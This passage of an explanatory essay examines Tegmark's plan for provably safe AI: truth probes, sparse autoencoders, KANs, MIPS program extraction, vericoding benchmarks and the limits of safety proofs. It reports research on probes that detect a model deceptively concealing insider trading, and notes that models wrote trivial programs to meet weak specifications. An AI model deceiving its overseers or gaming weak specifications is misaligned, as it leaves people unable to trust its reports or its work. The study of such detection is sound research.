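An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13B model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13. In the 70B model the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

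The mass-mean direction from the plausibility data changed the 13B model's verdicts, with a score of 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this result. A direction that changes a model's verdict may therefore encode something that only correlates with truth in that test. Marks and Tegmark also note that simple statements cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

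Word statistics could produce a truth direction too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts quickly and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

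### Negation and lies

Earlier truth probes often failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because a model may represent both truth and close association, such as that between Paris and France. The two occur together in affirmative statements, so a probe could be detecting either one. The table below again uses invented numbers, with the first coordinate standing for truth and the second for association.

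| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The mass-mean direction from the first two rows is (2, 2), which gives every negated statement a score of zero. With all four rows it is (2, 0), so association no longer affects the score. If the model represented association more strongly than truth, the first probe would classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

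Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found much the same structure in several model families. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a general truth direction and a second one that reverses in negated statements, and their detector is trained to separate the two. The detector was about 95% accurate on real-world scenarios in which a model lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of other features, which could fail on a different kind of text, and one of the researchers agreed that they could not rule this out.

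Detecting deception is also a different problem from detecting falsehood, because a model can mislead with true statements or repeat a falsehood it represents as true. Marks and Tegmark left deception out of their definition of truth. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for deception in situations such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but the team still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

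Other work casts doubt on whether one probe could work for every task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes for correct answers on different tasks pointed in largely unrelated directions. Marks and Tegmark studied statements rather than answers to questions, so this does not directly contradict their results, but a lie detector would have to handle both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) still describes the evidence as divided on how far truth directions generalise.

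### Features that are not single directions

The work on maps and truth looked for features that lie along single directions. Members of the group then questioned whether all features do. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for exceptions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It minimises

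‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ · (number of entries used)

where x is the activation, D holds the dictionary entries, E determines how much of each entry to use, and ReLU turns negative amounts into zero. The hope is that each entry corresponds to one understandable feature, without anyone having to choose the features in advance.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar entries and looked for groups whose activity could not be split into either independent parts or parts that never occur together. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, they found circles representing the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century.

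They then tested whether models use the circles. For questions like "Two days from Monday is", they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The test was necessary because GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly.

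They also thought the circle might represent time continuously, since "very late on Monday" landed slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. The days form a circle, but the points between them don't appear to represent intermediate times. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and irrelevant words such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Shifting the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large shift in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

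In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related shape for ordinary numbers. Mid-sized language models represented a number a roughly as a combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first part gives the number's size, and the pair with T = 10 gives its last digit. Together they form a kind of helix. Intervening on the helix changed the models' answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm.

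The group was more critical of sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). If an autoencoder's dictionary entries match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should do well where ordinary probes struggle. The researchers compared the two kinds of probe on more than 100 classification tasks, with too few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. This counts against using sparse autoencoders to detect a concept that people can already label. They may still help researchers find structure that nobody thought to look for, as they did with the circles.

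### How much of a large model can people read?

In 2024, Engels, Tegmark and their co-authors wrote that their field ultimately aims to turn complex circuits in future models into "formally verifiable programs". By December 2025, Engels, Neel Nanda and others had written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda had already told Wiblin in a podcast interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

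The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or training a probe. It develops more complicated methods only when those fail. The results on sparse autoencoders are a good reason to work in this order. The change has a drawback for Tegmark, because a probe that detects lies would help with diagnosis but would not supply the complete algorithm his plan needs.

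One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the pragmatic view, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. Leo Gao has defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks completely from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Gao and Nanda, credits the pragmatists with tying their work to what models do, but argues that both approaches are missing something.

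## Can what a network has learned be rewritten as formulas or verified code?

Tegmark's plan needs a network's whole algorithm in a form that a computer can check, whereas a lie-detecting probe reads only one property. His group has tried to extract such algorithms on small problems by designing networks that are easy to turn into formulas and by automatically converting ordinary networks into programs. More recently, he has put his hopes in AI that writes both the program and the proof.

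### Networks built from curves

Training a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard kind of network, adjusts the weights on the connections, while the units apply a fixed function. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Kolmogorov–Arnold Network (KAN), which learns the functions instead. Every connection has its own adjustable curve, a function of one variable, and the nodes only add up their inputs. Unlike a weight, which is a single number, a curve has a shape that a person can plot and perhaps recognise as a sine or a parabola.

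The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. One-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ), with p running from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1

Even multiplication needs only addition and functions of one variable, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning, since the functions it provides can be too jagged for a network to learn. Liu and colleagues kept the idea but replaced the fixed two layers with as many as a problem seems to need. They expect that the functions that come up in science can be built from smooth ones, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

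Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly at grid points. Training adjusts the coefficients that shape each piece. A researcher who wants more accuracy can refine the grid without restarting training.

Suppose some data come from exp(sin(πx) + y²), and a researcher who does not know this wants the formula.

1. She trains a KAN with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, which makes 2·5 + 5·1 = 15 curves. A penalty pushes curves towards zero unless they improve the fit.
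2. She prunes it. The software keeps a middle node only if its largest incoming and outgoing curves both exceed 0.01 in average size. Four of the five nodes disappear, and three curves remain.
3. She names the curves, which look like a sine of x, a parabola in y and an exponential of their sum. The software fits each as c·F(az + b) + d, where F is the named function and z the curve's input, to allow for shifts and stretches.
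4. She trains the remaining constants until the error falls to the limit of the machine's precision, and gets 1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two curves each give 1, the middle node adds them to get 2, and the last curve returns e², or about 7.39. The tiny final error is good evidence that she named the curves correctly. The method worked this well because the data came from a short formula made of familiar functions. A KAN can also fit an unfamiliar function, but then the researcher has no named function to match to the curve.

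For functions that a smooth KAN can represent, the theory predicts that doubling the number of grid intervals cuts the error sixteenfold, regardless of the number of inputs. In this example the reduction was closer to eightfold. On one differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a hundredth of the squared error of an MLP with about 10,000. On equations from Feynman's lectures, KANs and MLPs did about equally well. KANs usually took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters.

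Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on knot theory. The signature of a knot is a whole number that stays the same however someone deforms the knot, and a Google DeepMind team had trained an MLP to predict it from other properties. That MLP had about 300,000 parameters and was 78% accurate, while a KAN with about 200 reached 81.6%. But a lab at Georgia Tech soon found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reached 80%, which weakens the evidence for KANs. The formulas were also less tidy than the toy example suggests. DeepMind's human experts had found a simple fraction that was 83.1% accurate. The most accurate KAN formula reached 84.0%, but it was a complicated combination of sines, tangents and exponentials. Liu and colleagues got something close to the experts' fraction only by assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. They rediscovered several known relations between knot properties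 but found no new ones.

### Are KANs more accurate, and can people read them?

In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of arithmetic. MLPs did better on most of the ordinary datasets, including all eight image collections. KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks when the parameters were equal, but this advantage mostly vanished when the arithmetic was equal. They then gave the MLPs spline functions too, and these MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula. The advantage therefore came from the splines, not from placing them on the connections.

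Liu and colleagues had hoped, based on an experiment with a one-dimensional curve with five peaks, that KANs would forget less when they learn new tasks. Yu and colleagues found otherwise when they trained networks on the handwritten digits 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9. Afterwards the KANs got none of the first six digits right, while an MLP with 400,000 parameters still recognised 74% of the first group and 65% of the second.

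Assessments of KANs from 2026 are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN trained faster because it was much smaller. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. On a physics problem about whirl-shaped patterns, a KAN clearly beat an MLP with default settings, but tuning the MLP nearly closed the gap. After tuning, which network did better depended on whether the researchers limited training by passes through the data or by time.

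For Tegmark's purpose, it matters more whether people can still interpret a large KAN. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves (2026) put KAN layers into a language model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He could reconstruct all 884,736 of its curves, of which about 88% were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. He could remove the least active 20–25% with almost no loss, but an MLP tolerated similar pruning. Anyone can plot a single curve, but hundreds of thousands of active curves that feed into each other don't explain how the model produces a sentence. In the toy example, the explanation came from pruning fifteen curves down to three.

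### Turning a network into Python

The group's other method starts from a more conventional network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, software that converts a recurrent network into a Python program without human help. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
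yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ the updated hidden state and yᵢ the output. MIPS has to find formulas for f and g.

MIPS begins by searching for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect test accuracy. Even this network's weights look random, because many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. For instance, one layer can double a hidden number if the next layer halves it. MIPS uses this freedom to rewrite the network with the simplest weights it can find, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

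Then it replaces the hidden states with bits or integers. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the output digit and the carry. Integers show up as points on an evenly spaced grid. If a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the network could be storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, with each integer k stored as 1.5k + 0.2.

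After this replacement, f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them, partly with the brute-force search from AI Feynman. For addition, with input digits c and d and a stored carry b, it found

new digit = b XOR c XOR d
new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, or 011 and 001 in binary, the program starts with the lowest place:

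| Place | c | d | Carry in | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits make 100, which is 4. This is the method children learn for decimal numbers, and nobody had programmed it into the network.

The researchers then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and added the statements that the checker needed. The proof in the paper covers ten-bit inputs (the numbers from 0 to 1,023), although Tegmark said in his December 2023 talk that they had proved the program correct for "any numbers whatsoever". There are only about a million pairs of such numbers, so a computer could have tested them all. The example still shows that the whole process from training to proof can work, with a person doing the last part.

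MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved, including binary addition. The test conditions favoured MIPS, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to guess each rule from a pair of ten-item lists, while MIPS could train networks on as much data as they needed. Michaud and colleagues also discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure only how well MIPS extracts a rule from a network that has already learned it.

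MIPS failed on some tasks for reasons that also matter for larger networks. Some hidden states were noisy enough to put a few wrong entries in the table, and then no short formula fitted it. On tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. The search also grows rapidly with the number of bits. To interpret b bits, MIPS tries all (2ᵇ)! ways of matching clusters to bit patterns, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A language model's internal state would need far more than four bits.

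A correct program can also be hard to read. MIPS produced a formula with six alternatives and an extra stored bit for the bitwise AND of two inputs, which a programmer would write as a single operation. It had faithfully extracted a roundabout algorithm that the network had learned, as one might expect when networks can solve the same task in several ways.

### Asking the AI for the program

In 2023 Tegmark presented extraction as a fallback in case AI was not powerful enough to write the desired tool itself. By November 2025 he was proposing that powerful networks analyse what they know and export it as verified code. In this approach, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the specification, and an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. Mechanistic interpretability is then no longer essential, because the proof has to be about the program, which need not work the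 same way as the network.

In 2023 Tegmark worried that an AI might need human-level ability to export its knowledge. In 2025 he saw the link between ability and export as a reason for hope, conjecturing that smarter networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. As evidence, he notes that cats cannot code, while people can write programs for a modest part of what they know.

That is weak evidence for a trend that has to continue beyond human ability. Even if the fraction of knowledge that can be exported grows, the amount left in the network could grow too. If one model could export 10% of 100 units of knowledge and its successor 50% of 1,000, the amount left would rise from 90 units to 500. A company that deployed the successor directly could use all 1,000 units, while one that followed Tegmark's plan could use only the 500 that were exported.

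### How well does vericoding work?

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Rust (with the verification tool Verus). They took the tasks from existing benchmarks and software documentation, deleted any solutions, and used AI to translate many of the tasks between languages.

One task is again binary addition. The specification defines the number that a string of bits represents and requires a function whose output represents the sum of its two inputs. It doesn't mention carrying. It covers strings of any length, so meeting it requires a more general proof than the ten-bit one from 2023. The model has to supply both the algorithm and the proof. If the checker rejects them, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually with a limit of five attempts in all.

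| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark quotes the first column, the success rate from running all nine models and keeping any valid answer. This is legitimate because the checker identifies the valid answers, but the second column better measures what one model could do. Arithmetic on very large numbers, which includes the addition task, was harder, with combined rates of 48%, 5% and 13%.

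AI has improved quickly at the easier task of completing the proof for an existing program. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such problems, the best model solved 68% in June 2024 and 89% in 2025. The 96% that Tegmark cites is again a combined score. Apart from the June 2024 score, all these rates come from 2025 models that were not specially trained for these tasks. AI has since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, so current rates are probably higher, particularly for Lean.

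Nearly all the programs were short, typically under 100 lines, and success fell as solutions got longer. A practical application would be much larger. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying the messaging app Signal, which he expected to become the first formally verified app of its kind.

Neither the benchmark nor Signal tests the conjecture about exporting knowledge. People already know how to add binary numbers and send encrypted messages, and a model can draw on plenty of human code for both. A real test would be to ask an AI to write a conventional program that matches neural networks at something only they can do well, such as recognising what is in a photograph.

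### What would a proof of safety have to cover?

Tegmark's central argument is that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. This is true, but a proof rules out only what its specification forbids, and only if its assumptions hold. The argument therefore needs further premises to establish safety.

Formal verification requires people to specify what they want. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The proofs were valid, but they did not establish what the task's designers had intended. The models wrote trivial programs where a Dafny specification permitted them. These tasks were mostly single functions with a clear purpose, while nobody has a formal specification of "does not harm people".

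One reply is that a safety specification can be far simpler than the software it applies to. For example, "never send a message unencrypted" covers only a small part of what a messaging app does. Such specifications work well if people can list the dangerous behaviours in advance and define them in terms of what the program does. They work less well for an AI that gives advice, because the harm depends on what someone does with the advice.

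A proof's assumptions about the world must also be right. A proof about Signal's code would assume that the phone's processor works, and it could not prevent someone from reading messages over a user's shoulder. Tegmark wants guarantees that harm is impossible under the laws of physics, which would require a mathematical description of everything physical that affects the outcome.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, answer this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by making the description an explicit part of the guarantee. Their framework has a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is an improvement because outsiders can check a written world model for errors, which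 they can hardly do with assumptions inside a network. But the guarantee is still only as reliable as the world model. For steering a rocket, one of Tegmark's examples, engineers have equations that have been tested for centuries, but they have nothing comparable for predicting how a society would respond to a persuasive chatbot.

Finally, the useful knowledge must fit into a program that someone can verify, and a counting argument shows that this isn't guaranteed. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all possible n-bit tables can have a program that saves more than k bits. Fewer than one in a million can have a program that saves more than 20 bits. Trained networks are not random tables, and Tegmark expects knowledge about nature to be unusually compressible. But a model also learns many specific facts, such as who wrote which song, that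 don't follow from any general rule.

Tegmark thinks the vast majority of a large language model's parameters store facts, which developers could move into a database, leaving a much smaller algorithm to verify. This is plausible for knowledge of songs and capital cities. It is less clear how to separate facts from the algorithm for judgements such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, which may depend on many weak cues that are neither separate facts nor steps in a compact procedure.

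Unlike KANs and MIPS, vericoding can work even when the resulting program is long, because nobody needs to read the program if the specification is clear and the checker accepts the proof. However, the AI still has to find that proof, which usually depends on some structure in the program. If the only program that recognises sarcasm well is a long list of weighted cues, it is still a neural network, just written as code, and is no easier to prove safe than the original.
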